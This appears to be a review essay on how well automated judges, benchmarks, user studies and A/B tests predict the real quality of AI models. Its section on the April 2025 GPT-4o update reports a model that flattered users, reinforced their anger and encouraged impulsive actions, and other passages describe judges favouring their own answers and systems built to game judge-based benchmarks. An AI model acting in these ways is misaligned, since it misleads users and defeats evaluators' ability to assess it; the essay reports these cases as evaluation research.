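In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested judges on questions with known answers. They removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions and had a small model, gpt-oss-20b, choose between pairs of free-form answers without seeing the correct answer. The table compares the resulting model rankings with the models' accuracy. It also shows a direct method, in which the judge marks each answer as right or wrong.

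| Benchmark | Models | Kendall's τ, pairs | Kendall's τ, direct marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| GSM8K | 27 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 13 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| SimpleQA | 11 | 0.56 | 0.24 |

On the first four benchmarks, the Spearman correlation between the pairwise ranking and accuracy is above 0.9. The abstract gives this figure for all five, but agreement on SimpleQA is clearly weaker. Remeli and Hardt kept only models whose accuracies differed by at least one percentage point, which makes ranking easier. The effect seems small, because relaxing this rule on GSM8K lowered τ only from 0.85 to 0.82 while raising the number of models from 27 to 41.

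SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and gpt-oss-20b answered only 4.9% of its questions correctly. As a judge, it still put 78% of model pairs in the right order using pairwise comparison, compared with 62% using direct marking. Pairwise comparison was also better for two of the three other weak judges, but not for Google's Gemma 3 27B, where τ was 0.24 for pairwise comparison and 0.67 for direct marking.

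An automated judge may rank models fairly well even if it is poor at marking individual answers. Gemma marked 91% of attempted SimpleQA answers as correct, though even the best models were right only about half the time. Its marks were almost useless as estimates of accuracy, but they ranked the models fairly well because it rejected 8% to 22% of the answers from the three least accurate models and only 1% to 2% of those from the three most accurate.

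Superficial features can also help a judge. In about 58% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong. Using only those pairs lowered the average τ from 0.80 to 0.68, so the judge was still responding to something related to accuracy. Part of the explanation is that less accurate models more often kept repeating themselves after answering. Remeli and Hardt tested this on another judge, OpenAI's o3, by adding repetition to answers from BIG-Bench Hard. Adding it to answer A lowered A's chance of winning from 65% to 29%, and adding it to answer B raised A's chance to 81%. When only one answer was correct, repetition had no clear effect.

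Penalising repetition helped the judge because the weaker models happened to repeat themselves more. Stopping a model from repeating itself would win it more comparisons without making its answers more accurate. The study also measures the judge's agreement with accuracy, not human preference. It supports using judges where correctness matters most, but provides little evidence on whether their verdicts match people's preferences in advice or fiction.

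### Errors that do not cancel

Bias towards the first or second answer is the easiest to remove, because a benchmark can show the judge each pair in both orders. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that swapping the order lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points for three judges on LLMBar, a set of adversarial test cases.

Length is harder to correct for because judges differ. In the same study, three judges favoured longer answers, Claude slightly favoured shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. A correction designed for one judge may therefore be wrong for another. It also isn't clear that a benchmark meant to predict votes should remove this bias completely. *InspectorRAGet* analysed the MT-Bench data and found that longer answers won more often with both human experts and GPT-4.

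A judge may also favour its own answers. The original MT-Bench study had too little data to settle this, but Dubois and colleagues later compared three judges on AlpacaEval. Mistral Large's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo judged and 45.5% when Mistral Large judged, a difference of 12.8 points. However, Mistral Large also gave three other models higher win rates than GPT-4 Turbo did, by about 7 points on average, so favouring itself explains perhaps 6 points of the difference. The order of the five models hardly changed between judges, because most of the gaps between them were larger than this bias. A 6-point bias could easily change the order of closely matched models.

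Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than voters did and Anthropic's lower. Combining its verdicts with Gemini's reduced the bias. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that work with images also tended to give their own answers higher scores, and that they were even more sensitive to length than to order.

Developers can also write answers to exploit a judge. Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to give more detail, which raised its Arena-Hard score from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the same instruction lowered its score from 41.7 to 39.8, so the correction works against simple padding, but it doesn't protect against text written to manipulate the judge directly. Zheng and colleagues showed in 2024 that a fake model that gave the same answer to every prompt could get top scores on popular judge-based benchmarks.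 Remeli and Hardt's 2026 study did not test models optimised to win comparisons. A high correlation among ordinary models therefore doesn't show that a benchmark will remain reliable once developers have a reason to cheat.

### The choice of reference model

Comparing every model with one reference model saves money, because 22 models form 231 pairs but only 21 of those pairs include any given reference. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how this shortcut affects the rankings. They had five judges compare all pairs of 22 models on the 750 prompts of a newer version of Arena-Hard, then checked how the rankings would have looked with each model in turn as the only reference.

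With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average Kendall's τ between the single-reference ranking and the all-pairs ranking was 0.90. Agreement was highest (0.96) when the reference was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, and lowest (0.82) when it was o3, the strongest model. The judge preferred o3's answer to every other model's on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and when two models both lose to the reference, the prompt gives little information about which is better.

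Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the judge reaches different verdicts when comparing each model with the reference. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the reference and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that one model beats another on 55% of informative prompts, a benchmark needs 617 such prompts. That means about 1,010 prompts in total with o3 Mini and 1,370 with o3, both more than Arena-Hard contains.

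A mid-ranked reference is therefore the best choice for a full ranking. Developers can find one with little testing, because a trial on only ten prompts consistently identified the worst candidates. For three or fewer models, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs directly, which requires no more comparisons than adding an outside reference.

Agreement with people was much weaker. The average τ between the single-reference rankings and Arena's human ranking was 0.48, so about 74% of model pairs were in the same order. With 22 models, the 95% interval for this τ runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.7. Comparing all pairs did not solve the problem, as it gave a τ between 0.33 and 0.51, depending on the judge. The reference model can make agreement worse, but most of the disagreement with voters has another cause.

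In 2024, Li and colleagues reported a τ of 0.80 for the original Arena-Hard with 20 models. The studies differ in their models, judges and prompts, so it is hard to say why agreement was lower in the later one. The newer models may be closer in quality, which would make any ranking less stable. Another possible reason is that two thirds of the newer benchmark's prompts are difficult technical questions, while the human ranking covers all kinds of text conversations. Buyers should not assume that the high correlations from 2024 apply to current models.

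### Judging research agents

Research agents search the web and write reports that take people a long time to check. *DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole evaluation, with Gemini 3 Pro as the examiner. The examiner collects linked web pages, writes a question that requires several of them, and makes a checklist from their contents. It then compares two agents' reports answering the question. If neither report is clearly better, it generates a harder question, aimed where possible at the weaker agent's mistakes.

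The researchers compared the resulting ranking of six agents with the human votes on Arena's ranking of search models.

| Agent | Human rating | DR-Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Search | 1,201 | 1,084 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Grounding | 1,142 | 1,054 |
| o3 Search | 1,139 | 1,041 |
| Grok 4 Search | 1,138 | 958 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 Search | 1,130 | 921 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro High | 1,125 | 942 |

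The two rankings differ only in the order of the last two agents, so the Spearman correlation is 0.94. A random ordering of the six agents would do at least this well only one time in 120, but the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.6 to 0.99. Gao and colleagues also report correlations for six rival benchmarks, from −0.90 to 0.76. Four of those correlations are based on only four agents each, too few for a useful comparison.

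The Pearson correlation between the ratings is lower, at 0.74, and is not statistically significant with six agents. The human ratings of the five lowest-ranked agents lie within 17 points, so the best of them should win only about 52% of votes against the worst. DR-Arena finds much larger differences. In its ratings, o3 leads Grok 4 by 83 points, which implies that o3 would win 62% of the time, while their human ratings differ by one point.

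DR-Arena may be detecting real differences in accuracy that voters miss. Gao and colleagues suggest this for the one reversed pair, where the examiner penalised Claude for inventing numbers, which voters may have overlooked because Claude wrote well. Two experts who checked 64 rounds of questions and answers mostly agreed with the examiner's verdicts (Cohen's κ of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). This agreement supports the examiner as a judge of accuracy, but if voters barely notice these differences, DR-Arena's ratings will exaggerate how much more people like one agent than another.

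## Studies of people using AI for real tasks and products

Paid raters and arena voters compare answers but rarely need them. People who ask a company's AI assistant about a missing parcel, or use one to write a program, are trying to get something done and may never see a second model. Studies of this kind of use measure reported satisfaction, behaviour (such as returning, trying again or accepting a suggestion) or task success.

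### Satisfaction with a single search or conversation

Some search engines now place an AI overview, a generated summary, above their usual results. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores for these overviews with ratings from the people who ran the searches. In a controlled study, 31 participants made 554 queries. The researchers also collected 6,589 queries from about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine, who answered a pop-up question, and tested their methods on 1,318 of those queries. Both groups rated their satisfaction with the overview from 1 to 5.

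The table shows Pearson correlations with those ratings. The first two rows cover existing tools for checking generated answers. The last two both use the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, with and without records of what the user did.

| Basis of the score | Controlled study | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to sources (four tools) | 0.04 to 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| Relevance to the question (three tools) | 0.12 to 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.32 |
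| Predicted satisfaction, without behaviour | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Predicted satisfaction, with behaviour | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Faithfulness scores had almost no relationship with satisfaction, probably because few users check an overview against its sources. Faithfulness still matters, but satisfaction ratings are a poor way to test for it.

The behaviour records covered how long the overview and the results stayed on screen, which results the user opened, and whether the user rephrased the query. Search companies usually treat a long visit to a web page as a good sign, but after an overview it may mean that the overview left something out or made the user curious about a related subject. Wang and colleagues therefore had the language model interpret each signal before predicting satisfaction. Training a smaller model on 5,271 rated queries raised the correlation to 0.46, which accounts for only 21%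 of the variance in ratings. Behaviour records also exist only after people have used a product, so they cannot help a developer choose a model before release.

Predictions were closer in a study of customer service. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, Hong and Potteiger (2026) had GPT-4.1 read support conversations from a consumer-goods company and estimate each customer's satisfaction. They work for Dimension Labs, whose platform produced the estimates. Customers had rated 432 of the chats, and GPT-4.1 gave an overall score to 385 of these. The Spearman correlation between its scores and the customers' ratings was 0.65, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.71. Support chats may be easier to score than searches because customers often say whether they are happy with the help.

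In 83 chats, GPT-4.1's estimate differed from the customer's rating by at least two points. Hong and Potteiger read all 83 and found two common patterns. In 23 chats, GPT-4.1 gave a high score to a polite, fluent assistant that had not finished the customer's task. In 29, it gave a low score because the problem was unsolved, but the customer was pleased to have been heard or passed on to someone who could help.

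Without these 83 chats, the correlation rises to 0.91. Hong and Potteiger present this as the improvement a better prompt might achieve, and acknowledge that they have not tested one. The figure is even less informative than they suggest, because removing large disagreements produces a high correlation in almost any data. Two sets of random ratings, each spread evenly from 1 to 5, would correlate at about 0.83 after the same exclusion.

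The customer ratings in the study also may not represent all customers. Only 537 of 8,880 conversations, or 6%, had a rating. GPT-4.1's estimated ratings averaged 3.62 for these conversations and 2.91 for the rest, which suggests that satisfied customers are more likely to leave a rating. The size of the gap is uncertain because nobody could check the estimates for unrated conversations. The unrated conversations also include phone calls, whereas the 432 rated ones in the main test were all chats.

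### Why session-level and model-level figures are not comparable

The correlation of 0.65 for support chats is not directly comparable to the 0.85 that Gan and colleagues found across seven voice assistants, because the first uses ratings of single sessions and the second uses averages over many sessions. A single session's rating depends on the person, the problem and luck as well as the model, and averaging removes most of that variation.

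Suppose models' true average satisfaction has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and ratings of the same model vary with a standard deviation of 1.2. A benchmark that matched every model's true average perfectly would have a correlation with individual ratings of only

r = 0.3 / √(0.3² + 1.2²) = 0.24

With 1,000 ratings per model, each average has a standard error of about 0.04, and the same benchmark correlates with the averages at about 0.99.

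A high session-level correlation is equally uninformative about how models compare. The support study covers one company's service, so its correlation shows how well GPT-4.1 distinguishes good sessions from bad ones, not whether it could rank two assistants. GPT-4.1's errors suggest that it might well give a higher score to a new assistant that was more polite but completed fewer tasks.

### From test questions to conversations

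Experiments can measure task success without relying on anyone's opinion. For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) turned 396 multiple-choice MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement into conversations. In their main study, 650 participants answered some questions alone and others with help from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They could write to the assistant however they liked, and earned ten cents for each correct answer. The researchers also gave both models the full questions directly, 50 times each.

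When tested alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. Its lead shrank to 9 points when participants used the assistant from the start, and to 5 when they tried the question themselves first. The ranking stayed the same, but a buyer might have paid much more for a difference that users would barely notice.

The test was also a poor predictor of which questions people would get right. Across questions, a model's accuracy when working alone correlated at about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it. Noise explains little of this. Chang and colleagues calculated that if people using the model had been as accurate on each question as the model alone, the correlation would have been at least 0.88.

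Only 34% of conversations resembled the benchmark, with the user copying the question almost word for word and then submitting the model's answer. In the others, users left out information or asked a related question. When participants ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly alone, GPT-4o had given them the right answer in only 36% of conversations. It had given no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%.

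Participants also corrected the models' mistakes, which helps explain why the gap shrank. Participants using Llama were more accurate than the model alone on 44% of questions and less accurate on 39%. With GPT-4o, the figures were 15% and 57%.

When the models had to reply with a single letter, their accuracy on the benchmark differed from that of participants using them by an average of 21 percentage points. Letting the models answer in their own words reduced the difference to 10 points.

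Chang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to imitate their participants, so that researchers could run such tests without recruiting people. On new questions, the accuracy of simulated users correlated with that of real users at 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama. Testing the models alone gave correlations of 0.49 and 0.61, so the simulation added very little for Llama. The simulator was trained on conversations with the same two models, and the study does not show whether it would work for a third.

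### Medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues found a larger gap in a randomised trial, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked which condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever sources they normally would.

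When given the full descriptions, the models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively, which was no better than the control group. Participants often left out important details and did not always adopt a correct suggestion. Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures, which is another reason to check simulations against real users.

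Trained users can do much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with access to a language model chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. For one rare disease, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. The two trials used different cases and models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of training. But medical students know which details matter and can recognise a plausible diagnosis, which the general public often cannot do. A benchmark score may therefore predict success for expert users but not for other people.

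### Programmers' time and programmers' opinions

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how much AI helped 243 programmers, mostly students. Participants had 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, and the rest used one of seven models through a chat window or autocomplete, which suggests code as the user types.

Without AI, a task took 400 seconds on average. The table combines the chat and autocomplete versions of each model.

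| Model | Change in time per task | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 10 seconds longer | – |
| CodeLlama 34B | 64 seconds shorter | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 60 seconds shorter | 0.10 |

The model with the lowest benchmark scores saved users no time, but GPT-4o saved no more time than the older GPT-3.5. Among the chat models, GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama 34B on the HumanEval programming benchmark, yet its users were only 8.3% faster, with an interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. Each model version had only about 25 to 35 users, so the experiment could have missed sizeable differences. The GPT-4o users also took part later and were not randomly assigned. No model significantly changed the number of tasks people completed.

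The effect also varied by type of task. AI reduced the time spent on data manipulation by 26.3% but increased the time spent on algorithmic problems, the kind in HumanEval, by 11.4%. These figures are only suggestive because the experiment used just 17 tasks.

Acceptance rates and helpfulness ratings were unreliable guides to time saved. Programmers worked faster with CodeLlama 34B than with the 7B version but accepted fewer of its autocomplete suggestions (5% compared with 9%), though the difference in acceptance could be due to chance (p = 0.19). Accepted suggestions from the 34B model stayed in the code more often, so retention may be a better measure than acceptance. Participants rated chat as significantly more helpful than autocomplete, although they performed about equally well with both.

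### A model and the product built on it

The models in these experiments are old, and the gaps probably differ in size for current ones. Another difference between tests and use is that researchers usually run benchmarks through an API, a connection for software, while most people use a website or app that adds its own hidden instructions and settings. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical prompts through both routes to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

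Across nine benchmarks, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API. Adding leaked or publicly circulated system prompts, or changing the sampling and reasoning settings, did not reliably remove the gap.

The cause is unclear because companies do not disclose exactly which model answers in a chat product. The researchers also turned off memory and, where possible, web search, so they did not measure how well the products work with these features. But because the gap varied between systems and benchmarks, a buyer comparing API scores could choose the wrong chat product even if the benchmark measured the right abilities.

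### What an A/B test adds

An A/B test randomly assigns users of a product to the current version or a changed one and compares the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be noise must come from the change. The test also includes factors that a benchmark leaves out, such as speed, hidden instructions and the way people phrase their requests.

Such tests are slow and need many users. At Meta, each takes seven days. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, studied whether the company could predict the results of these tests by running new versions of its assistant on a fixed set of 4,832 prompts. They trained a classifier to estimate from each answer whether the user would return within six hours. They then used a formula to predict the change in engagement over seven days from the average score and other information about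 the new version.

They fixed the formula and tested it on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. The measure is F1, which penalises both false alarms and missed effects:

F1 = 2 × correct predictions / (predicted effects + significant effects)

Here the formula predicted 75 effects, 68 comparisons had significant ones, and 58 predictions were correct, so F1 is 116/143, or 81.1%.

| New version compared with the current one | Comparisons | F1, classifier alone | F1, full formula |
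|---|---|---|---|
| Different capability tier | 35 | 3.0% | 97.1% |
| Same capability tier | 78 | 63.0% | 66.7% |
| All | 113 | 34.3% | 81.1% |

The full formula never predicted an effect in the wrong direction, while the classifier alone did so 31 times, always with models from different tiers. Most of the formula's advantage comes from a label for whether the new model is more or less capable than the current one. Within a tier, which is the usual situation when a developer adjusts a system prompt, the advantage was only 3.7 points and could be due to chance. Of the 42 effects the formula predicted within a tier, 25 were confirmed and 17 were not statistically significant.

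The paper also reports a correlation of 0.96 between predicted and actual effects, but that sample includes data used to develop the formula. The 81.1% figure is better evidence, though one experiment supplied 36 of the 113 comparisons. Giving every experiment equal weight lowers F1 to 63.0%.

The engagement method outperformed five other automatic evaluators in use at Meta, including language-model judges. On a separate set of 157 comparisons, its F1 was 72.4%, compared with 46.7% for the best of the five. People may return to an assistant because it is useful, because it flatters them, or because its first answer failed, so there is no particular reason to expect a judge of answer quality to predict how often they return.

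Results from other companies are also mixed. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares offline scores with users' behaviour in two phases of development. The interval for the rank correlation between one score and dismissed suggestions was −0.95 to −0.09 in the first phase and −0.92 to 0.34 in the second. Another relationship changed direction between the phases. The paper concludes that the scores are not a validated way to rank how versions will perform with users.

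*A/B Agent* (2026) reports a clearer relationship, but for proposed product strategies, not AI models. A language model's overall scores for the proposals correlated with A/B test results at 0.67. The model would score a successful proposal above an unsuccessful one about 87% of the time.

### When a score could replace an A/B test

Even a strong correlation leaves many decisions uncertain. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) asks whether past changes in an offline score have predicted changes in users' behaviour. A score can match people's judgments of answers or rank models correctly and still fail to predict these changes.

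Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, gives a hypothetical example of an AI support agent. The true effects of changes on the offline score and on the share of customers helped have a correlation of 0.77. The offline effects have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the score measures each with a standard error of 1 point. The online effects are much smaller, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If a new version gains x points on the offline score,

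expected online effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

The actual effect varies around this value with a standard deviation of about 0.22, so a 1-point gain leaves a 33% chance that the new version helps no more customers than the old one. The gain must be at least 2.94 points to reduce that chance to 10%. If the chance of wrongly rejecting a version is also limited to 10%, a team could use the score alone to approve 14% of changes and reject 6%. The other 80% would still need an A/B test.

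Automated judges can also make a real improvement look like a loss. In Schultzberg's example, a judge recognises 90% of the current version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because the style is unfamiliar. A real improvement of 2 points then appears as a loss of 0.25 points.

He also applied the method to 183 tests of news headlines. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the online outcome was clicks. After he corrected for noise, changes in clarity accounted for only 2% of the variance in changes in clicks. He deliberately chose a score that was a poor match for clicks, so the result shows that measuring an irrelevant score precisely doesn't make it predictive, but it is little evidence about better-chosen scores.

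A developer who releases changes based on the score alone stops collecting evidence that the score works. Schultzberg recommends running A/B tests on a random sample of the changes already approved based on their scores.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

An A/B test can mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that was clearly more sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

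OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that offline evaluations generally looked good and that users in small A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users, a decision it later called wrong. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release specifically measured sycophancy.

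The A/B tests tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. A flattering model can do well on all of these, although Prolific found only a small advantage for flattery in votes. OpenAI had also added thumbs ratings as a new reward in training, so good thumbs ratings in the tests were weak evidence that the model had improved.

OpenAI has since said it will block releases over problems such as sycophancy even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let some users try new models and give direct feedback before release. Small trials can still miss rare harms. OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users. A harm affecting one user in 10,000 would probably not appear in a trial with 1,000 people, but it would affect 50,000 people among 500 million.

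## How benchmarks agree with one another, and how to choose among them

Most buyers cannot run an A/B test before they choose a model, so they depend on published benchmark scores. Many benchmarks rank models in similar orders. This agreement is not enough reason to trust any one of them, because it may show only that the benchmarks all measure general ability, and users may care about other things too.

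### A large general factor

Epoch AI calculated Spearman correlations between pairs of benchmarks in its database and found a median of 0.73. The median was only a little higher for two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests (0.79), than for two of different kinds (0.68).

Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. With so few, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.98, so the median is more informative than any single pair. Correlations also depend on how far apart the models' release dates are. One of the benchmarks, METR Time Horizons, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

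Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for common patterns in a larger table of public scores, with 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Developers test each model on only some benchmarks, so just 23.3% of the table's 11,172 cells contained a score. In the parts of the table without gaps, two factors (hidden quantities that each model has and each benchmark reflects to some degree) explained over 90% of the variation between models, and one alone explained 78% to 90%.

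The larger factor looks like general ability. Models with higher values on it tend to score higher on all 133 benchmarks, and the strongest recent models have the highest values. The smaller factor separates models that are relatively good at coding and long documents from those that are relatively good at competition mathematics and web research. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted scores on a benchmark with all others in its category hidden, and the predictions were not measurably worse. This suggests that subject matter explains little of the agreement between benchmarks.

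The estimate of two factors is less certain. The parts of the table without gaps were small, and one had 13 benchmarks but only six models. Six models can differ along at most five factors, so two factors would explain at least 40% of the variation even if the scores were random. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, needed eight factors to explain 90% of the variation in a table of 118 models and 114 benchmarks. Two were enough for the 57 subjects of MMLU. The number of factors therefore depends on the collection of tests, but in each case it is far smaller than the number of tests.

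### How to fill in missing scores

If benchmarks overlap this much, a model's known scores can predict its missing ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a tool called BenchPress that does this using matrix completion. Here is an invented example with one score missing.

| Model | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Coding 1 | Coding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% (1) | 50% (0) | 73% (1) | 50% (0) |
| B | 73% (1) | 50% (0) | 27% (−1) | 12% (−2) |
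| C | 27% (−1) | 12% (−2) | 73% (1) | 50% (0) |
| Average of A, B and C | (0.33) | (−0.67) | (0.33) | (−0.67) |
| New model | 88% (2) | 73% (1) | 50% (0) | ? |

The numbers in brackets are logits, calculated as ln[s/(100 − s)] for a score of s percent. They spread out scores near 0% and 100%, where models tend to bunch together.

On the three known tests, the new model is 1.67, 1.67 and −0.33 above the average of the other models, or 1 on average. A prediction from general strength alone would add 1 to the average for Coding 2, which gives 0.33, or 58%. But the new model is clearly better at maths than at coding. Suppose its advantage consists of a general part g and a specialism h, which helps in maths and hurts in coding:

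g + h = 1.67 and g − h = −0.33, so g = 0.67 and h = 1

The prediction for Coding 2 is then −0.67 + 0.67 − 1 = −1, or 27%. This fits the table, in which every model's logit is 1 lower on Coding 2 than on Coding 1.

BenchPress does the same on a larger scale. After putting all benchmarks on a common scale, it predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

overall average + offset of m + offset of b + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

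The two u values belong to the model and the two v values to the benchmark. The program is given no information about which tests cover maths. It starts with random values, then alternates many times between finding the best u for the current v and the best v for the current u. A penalty on large values makes it less likely to fit noise.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points, compared with about 11 for guessing each benchmark's average. They also searched for a small set of benchmarks that would predict the rest. Using GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, they got a median error of 3.93 points.

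That figure makes the predictions look somewhat more accurate than they are, because it counts the five known scores as predictions with no error, and the researchers chose the five using the same table. In a harder test, they predicted the scores of 27 models from older models and five randomly chosen scores, with a median error of 4.83 points. This test also counted known scores as having no error, which can distort the median. For example, the median error for Grok 3 Beta was 0.5 points with ten known scores, but the table had 21 scores for that model. Ten of the 21 errors were therefore counted as zero, and the median was the smallest of the other 11.

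BenchPress is useful for deciding which tests to run, but not for choosing between similar models. Its 90% prediction intervals are about 27 points wide. It ordered 92% of model pairs correctly when their true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, and 84% when pairs with smaller differences were included.

### Agreement between benchmarks and agreement with users

The table's 133 columns include Chatbot Arena's ratings and two benchmarks with automated judges, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. The overall error combines all columns, so it doesn't show how well BenchPress predicts human preference.

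Zeng and Papailiopoulos matched each benchmark with the one most correlated with it, and only five benchmarks had a best correlation below 0.85. Chatbot Arena's ratings were not among those five, so some other benchmark probably tracks them closely. But this is weak evidence, because two benchmarks could be matched with only five models in common, and with dozens of candidates, at least one correlation would probably exceed 0.85 by chance.

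A predictor could estimate Arena ratings to within 2% or 3% and still put the leading models in the wrong order. On Arena's November list, first and fifteenth place were only 34 points apart, which is 2.3% of a rating of 1,500.

More generally, a benchmark can agree closely with other benchmarks and still be a poor guide to what users like. Suppose its scores have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, while users' ratings have a correlation of 0.7 with it. The correlation r between the benchmark and the ratings must then lie within

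0.9 × 0.7 ± √[(1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.7²)] = 0.63 ± 0.31

That leaves anything from 0.32 to 0.94. The result depends on whether the part of the benchmark unrelated to general ability matches the part of users' taste unrelated to it, and comparisons with other benchmarks cannot show this. With human ratings of the same models, researchers can measure it as a partial correlation:

partial r = (r − 0.63) / 0.31

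If r is 0.75, the partial correlation is about 0.39, so the benchmark captures some of what users value beyond general ability, but at an r of 0.63 it captures none. These other qualities can matter a great deal when models are similar, as in RSI Arena, where chat benchmarks tracked votes far better than competition mathematics did.

Methods for choosing a small set of benchmarks can make this problem worse. Smola recommends a method called facility location, which chooses the set A that maximises

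F(A) = Σⱼ max r⁺ᵢⱼ, with the maximum over the benchmarks i in A

Here r⁺ᵢⱼ is the correlation between benchmarks i and j, with negative values set to zero. Each benchmark j thus counts according to how well its closest match in the set represents it. Smola gives the example of three nearly identical chemistry tests, two tests weakly related to them, an average of those two, and an outlier unrelated to the rest. Facility location picks one chemistry test and then the average. An entropy-based method also picks a chemistry test first, but then picks the outlier because it is the hardest to predict.

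On 11 tables of public results, facility location often predicted the remaining scores better than the entropy method did, and was never significantly worse. But a buyer would want to keep the outlier if it were the only test of something users care about, such as tone.

### Why similar benchmarks can give conflicting rankings

Benchmarks that test the same skill can also rank models quite differently. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ran 61 open models on 24 benchmarks. The average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order on average. The average τ was hardly higher between two mathematics tests (0.55) or two language-understanding tests (0.54).

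Zhang and colleagues suspected that some models had seen more training material resembling particular tests, so they trained every model on each benchmark's practice examples before testing it on separate questions. This produced 1,464 trained versions. The average τ rose to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks ordered about 88% of model pairs the same way, on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. For NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

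This suggests that much of the original disagreement came from differences in preparation. Train-before-test is useful to a company that will train a model for its own task, because it compares models after such training. It is less useful to someone buying a finished assistant, whose users will get the model as it is. The experiment used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the method would change the rankings of today's leading models.

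Whether two benchmarks appear to agree also depends on how researchers compare them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite a 2024 guide by Perlitz and colleagues to running such comparisons. One important choice is which collection of tests to compare a new benchmark with, because it could seem redundant beside one collection but not another. In *SimBA*, Subramani, Gomez and Diab (2025) examined three older collections and called two tests unrelated if each explained less than half of the variation in the other's scores. By that rule, 8% of pairs in MMLU were unrelated, compared with 38% in HELM and 62% in BigBenchLite.

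Subramani and colleagues also found that a single well-chosen test could reproduce the overall ranking from HELM's 16 tests with a correlation of at least 0.95. But when they added tests in random order, they needed an average of only 2.5 to reach the same correlation. Almost any small set of tests would have ranked these models similarly, so a high correlation with the overall HELM ranking is easy for a new benchmark to reach.

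The correlation between two benchmarks also depends on which models are compared. In the BenchPress table, a test of office work and a test of broad web searches correlate at 0.99, but only five models, all among the strongest, have scores on both. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that this correlation reflects the sample and does not mean the two tests measure the same skill.

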